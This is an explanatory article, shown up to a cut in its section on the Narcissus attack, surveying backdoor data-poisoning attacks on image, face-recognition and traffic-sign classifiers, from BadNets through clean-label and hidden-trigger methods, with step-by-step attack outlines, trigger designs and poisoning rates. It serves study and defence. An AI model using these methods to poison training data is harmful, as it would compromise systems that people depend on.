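# Backdoor attacks by data poisoning on convolutional networks for images, video, object tracking and crowd counting

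## What a backdoor is and how poisoned training data plants one

In a backdoor attack by data poisoning, the attacker alters a small part of a machine-learning model's training set so that the trained model works normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose. The hidden behaviour is called the backdoor, or trojan, and the pattern that activates it is called the trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every sign correctly except those with a certain sticker, which it reads as speed limits. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations to 2017. Those attacks targeted image classifiers, and later ones targeted video recognition, object detection, object tracking and crowd counting.

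### Convolutional networks and how training fits them

The attacked model is usually a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that suits images. An image is stored as a grid of numbers, with one per pixel in grey and three per pixel in colour. The network's first layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter. In an example from *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a 3 × 3 filter fits in 8 × 8 positions on a 10 × 10 image, so the feature map is 8 × 8. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a shape in one corner responds to it anywhere in the image.

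A pooling layer then shrinks each feature map, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Further convolution and pooling layers process the maps from earlier layers. In the standard classifier that *Survey on Deep Neural Networks in Speech and Vision Systems* (2019) describes, fully connected layers at the end combine the final maps into the output. The output is one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

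To train a network, the trainer collects labeled images and picks a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent then sets the weights automatically. It calculates how the loss changes with each weight, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole training set, without checking whether the labels are true.

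### Four kinds of output

An image classifier outputs one class label per image, and a video classifier outputs one per clip. An object detector outputs bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects it finds, with class scores for each box. Evaluators compare a predicted box with the true one using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two 10 × 10 pixel boxes are offset sideways by 5 pixels, they share 50 pixels and cover 150, so their IoU is one third. Many benchmarks count a detection as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5.

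An object tracker follows a single object that someone marks in the first frame of a video. It outputs the object's position, normally as a box, in every later frame. IoU is also a score for tracking. A crowd counter typically outputs a density map, a grid of small numbers in which each person contributes a total of one, spread over a few neighbouring cells. The sum of the map is the count, so a sum of 212.4 means about 212 people.

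These differences affect how an attacker falsifies annotations. For a classifier, the attacker swaps one label for another from a fixed list. For a detector, the attacker may delete or move a box, and for a crowd counter, the attacker rewrites a grid of numbers.

### The trigger and the poisoned training set

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, define a backdoor by a two-way condition: the network misbehaves if the input carries the trigger, and only then. (Real backdoors meet the second half loosely. The same researchers recovered patterns smaller than the attacker's original that set off the same backdoor.) They write the act of adding a trigger to an image x in a form that most of the field uses:

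x' = (1 − m) · x + m · t

Here t is the pattern, a set of pixel colours with the same dimensions as the image, and m is the mask, which holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was. A patch trigger might have a mask of 1 on a small square and 0 everywhere else. A blended trigger has a low value of m across the whole image. With m at 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern value of 250 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. Some attacks warp the image slightly, which moves pixels instead of covering them with a pattern. A single fixed m and t cannot describe these triggers, so papers write them as a general function T(x).

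In the basic attack the poisoned image x' also gets a new label y', the target class, which is the class the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. The victim then trains on the clean and the poisoned examples together. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, slightly simplified, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

Σ L(f_θ(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f_θ(x'), y') over the poisoned examples

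where f_θ(x) is the network's output and L the loss. They split the sum in two only to make the attack visible. The victim has one dataset and minimises one ordinary loss, and any weights that make both sums small contain the backdoor. As Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out, the content of a stamped and relabelled image contradicts its label, so the trigger is the only thing in it that connects the two.

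*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the attacker's goal as minimizing a weighted sum of three risks: that the model errs on clean inputs, that the trigger fails, and that a person or a program notices the poisoned images. The earliest attacks are the special case with a fixed trigger and zero weight on the third risk. In that case, the weight on the second risk is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, so an attacker who cannot change the loss function can still give the backdoor more weight by adding poisoned examples.

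From start to finish, the basic attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, a target class and some training images.
2. They add the trigger to those images and change the labels to the target class.
3. They return the images to the dataset, or post them online where the victim is likely to collect them.
4. The victim trains the network in the usual way and tests it on clean images, where it does about as well as expected.
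5. Once the network is in use, the attacker shows it an input with the trigger, and it outputs the target class.

### What the attacker controls

These steps describe a poison-only attack, in which the attacker changes only the training data. In a training-control attack, the attacker also controls some or all of the training and can, for example, pick a loss function that makes the backdoor easier to plant. Li and colleagues relate the two types to how the victim gets a model. Someone who downloads a dataset and trains their own model faces the first kind of attacker. Someone who pays an outside platform to do the training, or who downloads a finished model, may face the second. A victim who does the training can search the dataset for poison, but one who receives only a finished model cannot. An attack that needs only poisoned data also works for an attacker who controls training, but the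 reverse is not true, so a poison-only result is evidence of a wider threat.

Even for poison-only attacks, papers differ a lot in what they assume the attacker knows. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) assumes an attacker who controls up to half of the training set and has access to the victim's architecture, training algorithm and possible defences. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, assume an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model. It is less clear how often anyone carries out such attacks outside a laboratory. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, though it also cites work showing that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of some public datasets. The real incidents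 it lists involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, and none is a backdoor in a vision model.

Attacks also differ in whether they change labels. A dirty-label attack alters both the training inputs and their labels or annotations. A clean-label attack alters only the inputs, which suits an attacker who can supply images but cannot control how the victim labels them. A dirty-label attacker takes images from other classes and relabels them, while a clean-label attacker has to alter images that already belong to the target class, since only those will carry the target label. Clean-label attacks avoid labelling errors that anyone looking through the training set could spot, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. However, Li and colleagues describe them as usually less effective, and NIST notes that they typically need more poisoned samples.

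Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack forces an output the attacker chose, such as a particular class. An untargeted attack only makes the model fail, for example by causing a tracker to lose the person it is following without steering it anywhere in particular. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Corallo and colleagues apply "untargeted" to attacks that send each class to a different wrong class by a fixed rule, such as every digit to the next one up. By the definition here, those attacks are targeted, because the attacker chose every output. In NIST's taxonomy, "targeted poisoning" means an attack on a few particular test inputs.

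### A worked example, and how to read the rates

In an invented example, a training set has 50,000 images in 10 equal classes, one of which is "ship". An attacker picks 500 images from the other nine classes, puts a small white square in the corner of each and relabels them all "ship". The poisoning rate is the share of all training examples that the attacker altered, here 500 / 50,000 = 1%.

The victim trains on this set and tests the network on 10,000 new images, 1,000 per class. Without the square, the network gets 9,350 right, a clean accuracy of 93.5%. The same network trained on unaltered data would have got 9,400 right, or 94.0%. The victim sees only the 93.5% and has little reason to worry. Clean performance is how well a backdoored model does on inputs without the trigger. Classifiers are measured by clean accuracy and object detectors by mean average precision, which combines how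 many of the true objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.

The attacker now adds the square to the 9,000 test images that are not ships. The network labels 8,730 of them "ship", so the attack success rate is 8,730 / 9,000 = 97.0%. Including the real ships can inflate this rate. Suppose the square had no effect, and the network labelled 940 of the 1,000 real ships "ship", along with 60 other images by mistake. The success rate would be 10% over all 10,000 images but only 0.7% over the 9,000. Guo and colleagues exclude the target class, but the definitions in Li and colleagues and in *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) do not. The choice makes little difference when success rates are near 100%, but it can change the conclusion for weak attacks on datasets with few classes.

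Other details of the definition also affect the success rate. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), which attacks face recognition, accepts a prediction only if the network gives it a probability above 0.85. It also reports how often patterns other than the real trigger produce the target label, though they should have no effect. For tasks beyond classification, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalises the success rate to the share of triggered inputs that cause the misbehaviour the attacker wanted, such as a missed object. Researchers then choose what counts as misbehaviour in each paper, so percentages from different papers may not measure the same thing.

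The invented numbers are plausible. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in four classifiers, for handwritten digits, traffic signs and two sets of faces, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. They poisoned far more of the training data than in the invented example, between 10% and 20%. The attacks succeeded 97.0% to 99.9% of the time, and accuracy was 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points lower than with clean training.

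Poisoning rates need the same care, because some papers quote them for the whole training set and others for one class. Guo and colleagues use separate symbols for the two. Suppose the 50,000 images fall into 100 classes of 500 each, and a clean-label attacker stamps 250 images of the target class. The same attack then has a rate of 250 / 500 = 50% for the class and 250 / 50,000 = 0.5% for the whole set, a hundredfold difference. When all the poisoned images are in one class, the ratio between the two rates equals the size of the whole set divided by the size of that class, so it is 10 for 10 equal classes and 1,000 for 1,000 equal classes. A clean-label attack reported as needing 50% may therefore involve fewer altered images than a dirty-label attack reported as needing 1%.

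### Adversarial examples and other kinds of poisoning

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change, usually too faint to notice, that makes an unaltered model give a wrong answer. The attacker computes that change at test time, often by querying the model many times, and it typically works on only one image. A backdoor attacker has to interfere before or during training, but the same trigger then works on many images with no further computation. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

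Poisoning without a trigger has two main forms. Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, so the victim can usually notice it from routine performance figures, which a backdoor barely changes. Targeted poisoning, as NIST defines it, changes the model's output on a few images the attacker chose in advance, and the attacker doesn't need to modify those images at test time.

Backdoors and adversarial examples can overlap. Some adversarial perturbations work on many images, and some backdoor attackers use adversarial perturbations as triggers, in which case part of the success would have come without any poisoning. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) measured that part by generating perturbations with four different networks and testing them on two copies of a classifier, one trained on clean data and one on data with a 1%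 poisoning rate. The perturbations produced the chosen label 41% to 76% of the time on the clean copy and 82% to 97% of the time on the poisoned copy. Poisoning added about 34 percentage points on average, so more than half of the success on the poisoned copy was possible without a backdoor. For a white square in a corner, the clean-model rate is probably close to zero, so researchers can skip measuring it. For a trigger optimised against a neural network, the success rate is little evidence of the backdoor's effect unless the paper also reports the same trigger's rate on a clean model.

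## 2017: the first backdoored image classifiers

Most later attacks on image classifiers build on two papers from 2017. In August, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that an attacker who trains a handwritten-digit or traffic-sign classifier on the victim's behalf can plant a backdoor in it. In December, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Xinyun Chen et al., 2017) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a face recognition network just by adding a few images to its training set.

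### BadNets: the attacker does the training

The victim in BadNets lacks the computing power to train a large network, so they send their training data and a description of the network to an outside company, which returns the trained weights. The victim tests the network on images they kept back and accepts it if it is accurate enough. The company is the attacker, and it can add poisoned images, change settings such as the learning rate, or edit the weights by hand. It cannot change the network's architecture, because the victim specified it and would notice. Under these rules BadNets is a training-control attack, although Gu and colleagues relied mainly on poisoned data.

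The outcome was uncertain because the architecture was fixed. An attacker who could change the architecture could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. With a fixed architecture, the attacker has to find weights that make one ordinary network both classify images and respond to the trigger.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and classified 99.5% of digits correctly when trained on clean data. The trigger was either one bright pixel in the bottom-right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. They stamped the trigger onto copies of randomly chosen training images, relabelled the copies and added them to the training set. In 90 attacks, one for each ordered pair of digits, they labelled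 triggered images of one digit as the other. In a further attack, they labelled every triggered digit as the next one up.

In each of the 90 single-pixel attacks, the backdoored network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered images, and its error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's. The next-digit-up attack worked on 99.4% of triggered images, with an error on clean digits of 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the clean network. Gu and colleagues found that some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

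A single pixel can serve as a backdoor trigger on MNIST because the bottom-right corner is dark in every clean image, so a bright pixel there always indicates the attacker's label. The poisoning rates were also high. Gu and colleagues report that the attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, and *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) lists the rates in BadNets as 10%, 30% and 50%. Higher rates made the trigger more reliable but increased the error on clean images. For some attacks, Gu and colleagues also had to change the step size or batch size before training converged, which an attacker who controls only the data could not do.

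### The stop sign

The traffic-sign experiments used Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes image regions that might contain a sign and then classifies each one. Gu and colleagues trained it on 8,612 images of US roads to recognise stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers pasted the trigger digitally onto the lower part of the sign, scaled it to fit the sign's bounding box, and changed the label of triggered stop signs to "speed limit". They do not give a poisoning rate for these experiments.

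The backdoored detectors classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the clean detector, 89.3% for the detector backdoored with the square, 87.1% for the bomb and 90.2% for the flower. Gu and colleagues reported a loss of under 1%, which is right for the square and the flower but not for the bomb. Losses also varied by class. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a victim who checked each class separately might well have become suspicious.

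They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and took a single photograph of it. The detector classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Systematic tests with physical objects came later.

In an untargeted version of the attack, signs with the trigger were given a random wrong label. The backdoored detector correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square, compared with 82.0% for the clean detector, so the square's own interference explains only a small part of the failure. Accuracy on signs without a trigger fell by 3.6 points.

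### The backdoor that survived retraining

Many people build an image classifier by taking a network that someone else has trained and retraining part of it for their own task, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive this. In their scenario, the victim downloads the backdoored US network to classify Swedish signs into five categories. The victim keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on only clean Swedish images.

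The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger. A Swedish network built the same way from a clean US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively. So the backdoor survived, but in a weaker, untargeted form. The data used to train the victim's new layers didn't contain the trigger, so nothing tied the trigger to a particular Swedish class.

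The abstract's better-known figure, an average accuracy drop of 25% when the trigger is present, required an extra step. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the US network that became active only when the trigger was in the image. They multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by 20 before passing the network on. After retraining, accuracy was 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. The 25 points seem to be the gap between this 45.1% and the 70.2% that the clean network scored on triggered signs. By the same measure, poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Multiplying the weights by 100 lowered triggered accuracy to 30.8%, but clean accuracy fell to 59.4%, which a victim would probably notice. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues call this step "backdoor strengthening" and present it as a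 separate attack strategy, which only works for someone who can edit the weights.

To judge whether a victim might download such a network, Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public collection of pretrained networks, with 39 models. They found no checksum, a short code for verifying that a file is the original, for 22 entries. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file. They guessed that its author had updated the file but not the checksum. None of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch.

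### Face recognition with a few dozen poisoned images

Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the victim's network and sees none of the victim's training images. The attacker can only add their own images, with any labels they like. Chen and colleagues had in mind an insider on a data-collection team who can slip in a few pictures unnoticed. In the terms used for BadNets, this is a poison-only, dirty-label attack.

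Their dataset had about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer convolutional network, on it from scratch. When trained without poisoned images, it recognised 97.83% of test faces.

The attack that needed the fewest poisoned images used one photograph of a face as the trigger. Chen and colleagues made five copies with slight random noise, labelled them as a different person and added them to the training set. In all ten repetitions, the network identified the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies as that person. Five images in 600,000 is a tiny poisoning rate, but this backdoor has only been shown to work on near-copies of a single photograph.

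A trigger that works on anybody's face required more images. Chen and colleagues blended a pattern, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a fixed grid of random pixels, into randomly chosen faces. The attacker can keep the pattern faint in the training images, which someone might inspect, and make it more opaque when using the backdoor later.

| Pattern | Opacity in training | Opacity in use | Success with 115 poisoned images | Success with 577 |
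|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 2% | 10% | 37.3% | 93.0% |
| Hello Kitty | 2% | 20% | 83.0% | 99.9% |
| Random pixels | 20% | 20% | 53.7% | 75.0% |
| Random pixels | 20% | 50% | 97.4% | 99.97% |

The random pattern needed a higher opacity than the cartoon, but at 20% it was still difficult to notice, while the cartoon looked like an obvious watermark. Clean accuracy stayed above 97% in all of these runs.

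Chen and colleagues also tested glasses as a trigger, because a person can wear them in front of a camera but can't blend a cartoon into their own face. With 57 poisoned images of people wearing digitally added, medium-sized glasses, the attack worked about 90% of the time for both purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses. They then faded the glasses to 20% opacity in the training images but kept them solid when attacking the trained model. With 57 images, medium or large purple sunglasses still succeeded more than 90% of the time, but large black frames succeeded only 7.25% of the time. Medium black frames reached 22.13% with 115 images. With 577 images, every pair of glasses succeeded more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sunglasses did better because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

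Fifty-seven poisoned images are about 0.01% of the dataset, but the average person in it has about 470 pictures, so 57 more would make up about 11% of the pictures under that person's name.

For a physical test, five friends posed for photographs from five angles in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses. Digitally edited images alone did not plant this backdoor, so the attacker also had to add some real photographs. Chen and colleagues tested each person on a network poisoned with edited images and 20 photographs of the other four people, but none of the person being tested. With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached 100% success after 40 poisoned images, and the other three were below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well. After 80 poisoned images, everyone succeeded from at least one of the five angles.

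The last experiment used VGG-Face, a 38-layer network whose first 37 layers other researchers had already trained on clean faces. Only the last layer learned from the poisoned data. This made some attacks much harder. Hello Kitty needed 1,154 images to reach 92.7%, and the faded sunglasses needed the same number to pass 95%. But the random pixels now needed only 11 images to reach 99.9%, and the single-photograph attack still worked with five. Clean pretrained layers are therefore not a reliable protection, because their effect depends on the trigger. Chen and colleagues also tried a simple filter that removed the 5% of training images farthest from the average image, but it removed none of the poison from either the single-photograph attack or the faded-glasses attack.

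### The trojaning attack

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) attack an already trained network without access to its training data or its original training process. They compute a trigger that strongly activates a few chosen neurons, then retrain the later layers on synthetic images so that activating those neurons makes the network predict the target class.

Across five networks, the trigger worked on about 97% of inputs and added 2.35% to the error on normal ones. The word "trojan" is older than this paper, which first appeared as a 2017 technical report from Purdue University, though writers often trace the word to it. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) cites a 2013 article by Geigel titled "Neural network trojan", and *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) used the word in the same year as the Purdue report for backdoors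 that a vendor trains into a network before selling it.

### Which details decide whether an attack works

The 2017 experiments differ in too many ways to show why one trigger succeeds and another fails. Later papers are also hard to compare. Those that Abad and colleagues surveyed used poisoning rates from 0.5% to 50% and patch triggers ranging in size from a single pixel to a quarter of the image. A few groups have since varied these factors systematically.

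*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared four triggers on three networks and two datasets, Flowers (4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes). All three networks were pretrained on a large general collection of photographs. In each run, triggered images from the other classes replaced 10% of the target class, which is about 2% of the whole training set for Flowers and 1% for CIFAR-10. The triggers were a black square in a fixed place, the same square in a random place, faint sine-wave stripes across the whole image, and a "low-variance" pattern built from directions in which the training images hardly vary. The success rates were as follows.

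| Dataset and network | Fixed square | Random square | Sine stripes | Low-variance pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 75% | 64% | 24% | 26% |
| Flowers, NasNet | 65% | 58% | 18% | 6% |
| Flowers, NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 74% | 61% | 90% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet | 74% | 53% | 63% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 43% | 79% | 16% |

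With the same share of the target class poisoned, the attack's success rate ranged from 6% to 90%. The best trigger also changed with the dataset. The fixed square worked best on Flowers with every network, while the stripes worked best on CIFAR-10 with two of the three. Abad and colleagues later left blended triggers out of their own comparison of trigger designs because, they said, the square had proved most effective in this work. That was true for all three networks only on Flowers.

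Abad and colleagues trained more than 10,000 backdoored classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 200-class TinyImageNet. They used four pretrained networks and kept most of the layers fixed. They put a black, white or green square in the middle or a corner of the image, with sides 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's, and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the whole training set.

Trigger size had the largest effect. For ResNet-152 with a black square in the bottom-right corner and a 1% poisoning rate, the attack's success rate rose from 40% to over 90% when the side of the square grew from 6% to 8%. In another setting, a larger square raised the success rate on GoogLeNet from about 10% to over 80%. A 10% rate here means the trigger had no effect, because Abad and colleagues include images of the target class when they calculate success.

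Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size matters more than the poisoning rate, and that the rate hardly matters with the largest square. The comparison is reasonably fair because they vary both the area of the squares and the poisoning rate by a factor of four, but their conclusion holds only for the range they tested. Chen and colleagues raised the success rate of the large black frames from 7% to over 90% by using ten times as many poisoned images. Truong and colleagues found that the sine stripes worked very well on CIFAR-10 with only 2% of the target class poisoned, about 0.2% of the whole set, whereas the randomly placed square needed rates they call impractical.

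At the other extreme, Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put a 3 × 3 white square in the corner of MNIST digits and of clothing images in the same format, and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training set. The attack succeeded between 96.7% and 100% of the time, and the higher rates made almost no difference. Together, these results suggest that the poisoning rate matters when a trigger is faint, small or changes position, but not once the trigger is easy to learn. If so, a test with a white square in a fixed corner would need rates well below 5% to show the effect of the rate.

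The position of the square matters, even though convolutional filters slide over the whole image. Truong and colleagues found that moving the square around at random lowered the attack's success rate by between 7 and 24 percentage points. Abad and colleagues kept the square in one place per attack and found that the best place depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small squares worked better in the corners than in the middle. On TinyImageNet, they worked in the middle and mostly failed in the corners, with success near 0%. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in TinyImageNet are usually not centred, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

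No colour of square was best everywhere, and contrast with the pixels it covers seems to be what matters. Black squares failed in the corners of MNIST images, which are already black, while white ones worked. On CIFAR-10 with a 0.5% poisoning rate, the attack on GoogLeNet succeeded about 10% of the time with a small black square and almost 90% with a small white one. The two squares were also in different corners, but Abad and colleagues report the same effect with the corner held fixed.

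**Source classes.** Truong and colleagues also compared drawing all the poisoned images from one class with spreading the same number across every class except the target. Spreading them out raised the success rate by 18 to 46 percentage points, for example from 27% to 73% for NasNet on CIFAR-10. They think the network learns the trigger better when it appears on many kinds of image with the same label. Part of the gap may come from the test, which appears to use triggered images of every class except the target, including classes that the one-class attack never poisoned.

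The studies are hardest to reconcile on the effect of architecture. Abad and colleagues found VGG-19 the easiest network to backdoor and AlexNet, which is older and shallower, the hardest. They argue that networks with more capacity are more vulnerable because they can store patterns from a handful of examples. Truong and colleagues' results only partly agree. NasNet-Mobile, the smaller version of NasNet, was the hardest network to backdoor on Flowers, but on CIFAR-10 the stripes worked better on it than on the full NasNet.

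Khan and Abusaqer's results are a bigger problem for the capacity argument, because they used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest instead of deep neural networks. Logistic regression on 784 pixels and ten classes has only 7,850 weights, yet it gave the target label to between 96.7% and 98.9% of triggered images. A fixed white patch evidently takes very little capacity to learn. Capacity might still matter for triggers that are harder to learn. Abad and colleagues are not sure why AlexNet is different, but they suspect that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, plays a part.

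Abad and colleagues also conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch than when it reuses pretrained layers. Their main evidence is AlexNet, where the attack's success rate was close to 0% when they trained only the last layer and rose when they also trained the other fully connected layers. Chen and colleagues' results with VGG-Face support this conclusion for the cartoon and sunglasses triggers but contradict it for the random pixels, so it probably does not hold for every trigger.

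Retraining after the attack also gave mixed results. When Truong and colleagues continued training their backdoored networks on a smaller set of clean images, the attack's success rate fell to 18% or less for every combination of dataset, network and trigger in the table, which made fine-tuning an obvious candidate for a defence. Gu and colleagues' backdoor survived retraining on clean Swedish signs, but their victim had not retrained the convolutional layers, which contained the neurons that detected the trigger.

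## From 2018: hidden triggers and correctly labelled poison images

Anyone who looked through the training data of the 2017 attacks could have noticed wrongly labelled images and out-of-place patches or patterns. Even a crude filter can reduce the number of images to inspect. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) mixed 100 poisoned images into a training set of 50,000 and ranked the whole set with a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images. The 300 images whose labels fitted worst included about 20 poisoned ones, some of them clearly mislabelled. From 2018 onwards, some researchers looked for attacks that keep the labels correct, others for triggers that are harder to see, and a few for both.

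### Why correct labels weaken an attack

The obvious way to avoid wrong labels is to stamp the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 black-and-white pattern in one corner. Just 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the training set) were enough for a very successful attack when they changed the labels. But with correct labels, even 1,250 poisoned images (a quarter of the target class) raised the success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

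The difference comes from how training adjusts the weights. If a picture of a truck has the trigger and the label "bird", the network's loss on it stays high until the network uses the trigger. If the picture shows a bird instead, the network can classify it correctly by recognising the bird, which it has to learn to do anyway for the clean pictures of birds. The loss is then low, so training does little to make the network rely on the trigger.

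Poisoning more of the target class helps the attack, but only up to a point. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) write in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* that the network should treat the trigger as a sufficient but not necessary sign of the target class. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in a class, the network relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified all the clean images of that class.

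### Making the image harder to classify

To solve this, Turner and colleagues damaged the natural content of the poisoned images just enough to make the trigger easier for the network to learn, while a person would still agree with the label. They did this in two ways.

One uses a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images from short lists of numbers. The attacker finds the list z₁ that best reproduces an image of the target class, and the list z₂ that best reproduces an image of another class. They then generate a mixture

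x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂)

where G is the generator and τ is how far the mixture moves towards the wrong class. At τ = 0.2, which the researchers settled on, a frog that is a fifth of the way to a horse still looks like a frog, though a rather blurry one.

The other way uses adversarial perturbations. The attacker takes a separate, already trained classifier and looks for the small change to the image that raises its loss on the correct label the most:

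x_adv = the x' that maximises L(f(x'), y), subject to ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

They then add the trigger to x_adv and keep the label y. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300, measured as the straight-line distance between the two images' pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so at this distance each value typically changes by about 5 brightness levels out of 255.

With adversarial perturbations and a fully visible trigger, 75 poisoned images (1.5% of the target class) gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Interpolation was less effective. Turner and colleagues think this is because its blurry images contain few clear features, so the network learns to use the trigger when the image offers little other information. An attacker needs the network to follow the trigger even when the image clearly shows something else. Their explanation is supported by an experiment in which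 adding a little random noise to the poisoned images made the attack stronger and adding a lot made it weaker.

They also measured the loss on poisoned images during training, with and without the trigger. It was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the network had learned to classify those images by the trigger and not by their content.

The corner pattern was still easy to see, so Turner and colleagues made it fainter by raising or lowering the pixels by 16 brightness levels instead of replacing them. They also put a copy in each corner. The random flips and crops used in most training pipelines made the single-corner trigger nearly useless, but the four-corner version worked better with them than without. In the final version, the attack succeeded with at least 300 poisoned images (6% of the class and 0.6% of the whole set). Wherever the faint pattern worked more than 20%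 of the time, showing the trained network the full-strength pattern raised success to almost 100%. The method later failed on video classifiers.

### Poison images that do not contain the trigger

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, left the trigger out of the training data. Their attack targets transfer learning in which the victim retrains only the last layer. The fixed layers convert each image into a list of numbers, called its features, which are the last layer's only input.

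The attacker uses this to make an image that looks like the target class but has the features of a triggered image from another class. Starting from a target image t and a source image with the trigger pasted on, s̃, they solve for the poison image z:

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², subject to every pixel of z being within ε of t

where f gives the features and ε is 16 brightness levels. For the backdoor to work on new images and with the trigger in any position, the attacker makes many poison images together. In each round they paste the trigger at random places on a fresh batch of source images, pair each poison image with the nearest triggered one in feature space, and move it slightly closer. When the victim retrains the last layer, the poison images pull the boundary between the classes until many triggered source images fall on the target side. Someone who found the poison images would still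 not know what the trigger looked like.

Most of the experiments used two-class problems from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a trigger that covered less than 2% of the image. Saha and colleagues added 100 poison images to 800 clean images of the target class. The network still classified 98.2% of clean images correctly, but only 43.7% of triggered source images, so the trigger worked on about 56% of them. With 400 poison images, it worked on about 79%. An ordinary attack with a visible patch and wrong labels had similar success rates of 58% and 78%, so hiding the trigger made little difference in this setting.

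The setting favours the attacker, however. With 20 classes, the attack succeeded 69% of the time when the attacker picked one source class in advance, but only 31% when the trigger had to work on every class. It also got weaker when the victim retrained more layers, because retraining changed the features the attacker had matched. In a test with poison images built from an earlier layer's features, the trigger fooled the network about 50% of the time if the victim retrained one layer and 35% if they retrained three.

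Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, found that the attack is ineffective on networks trained from scratch, and designed one that works on them. Their attack matches gradients instead of features. The attacker alters correctly labelled images so that training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training on triggered, mislabelled images would.

### Narcissus: a trigger that resembles the target class

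All of these attackers need images from classes other than the target. Someone who contributes pictures of their own face to a face recognition dataset may not have pictures of the other people in it, or even know who they are. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, designed an attack for this case. The attacker has examples of the target class and some public images of the same general kind, whose classes do not appear in the victim's data.

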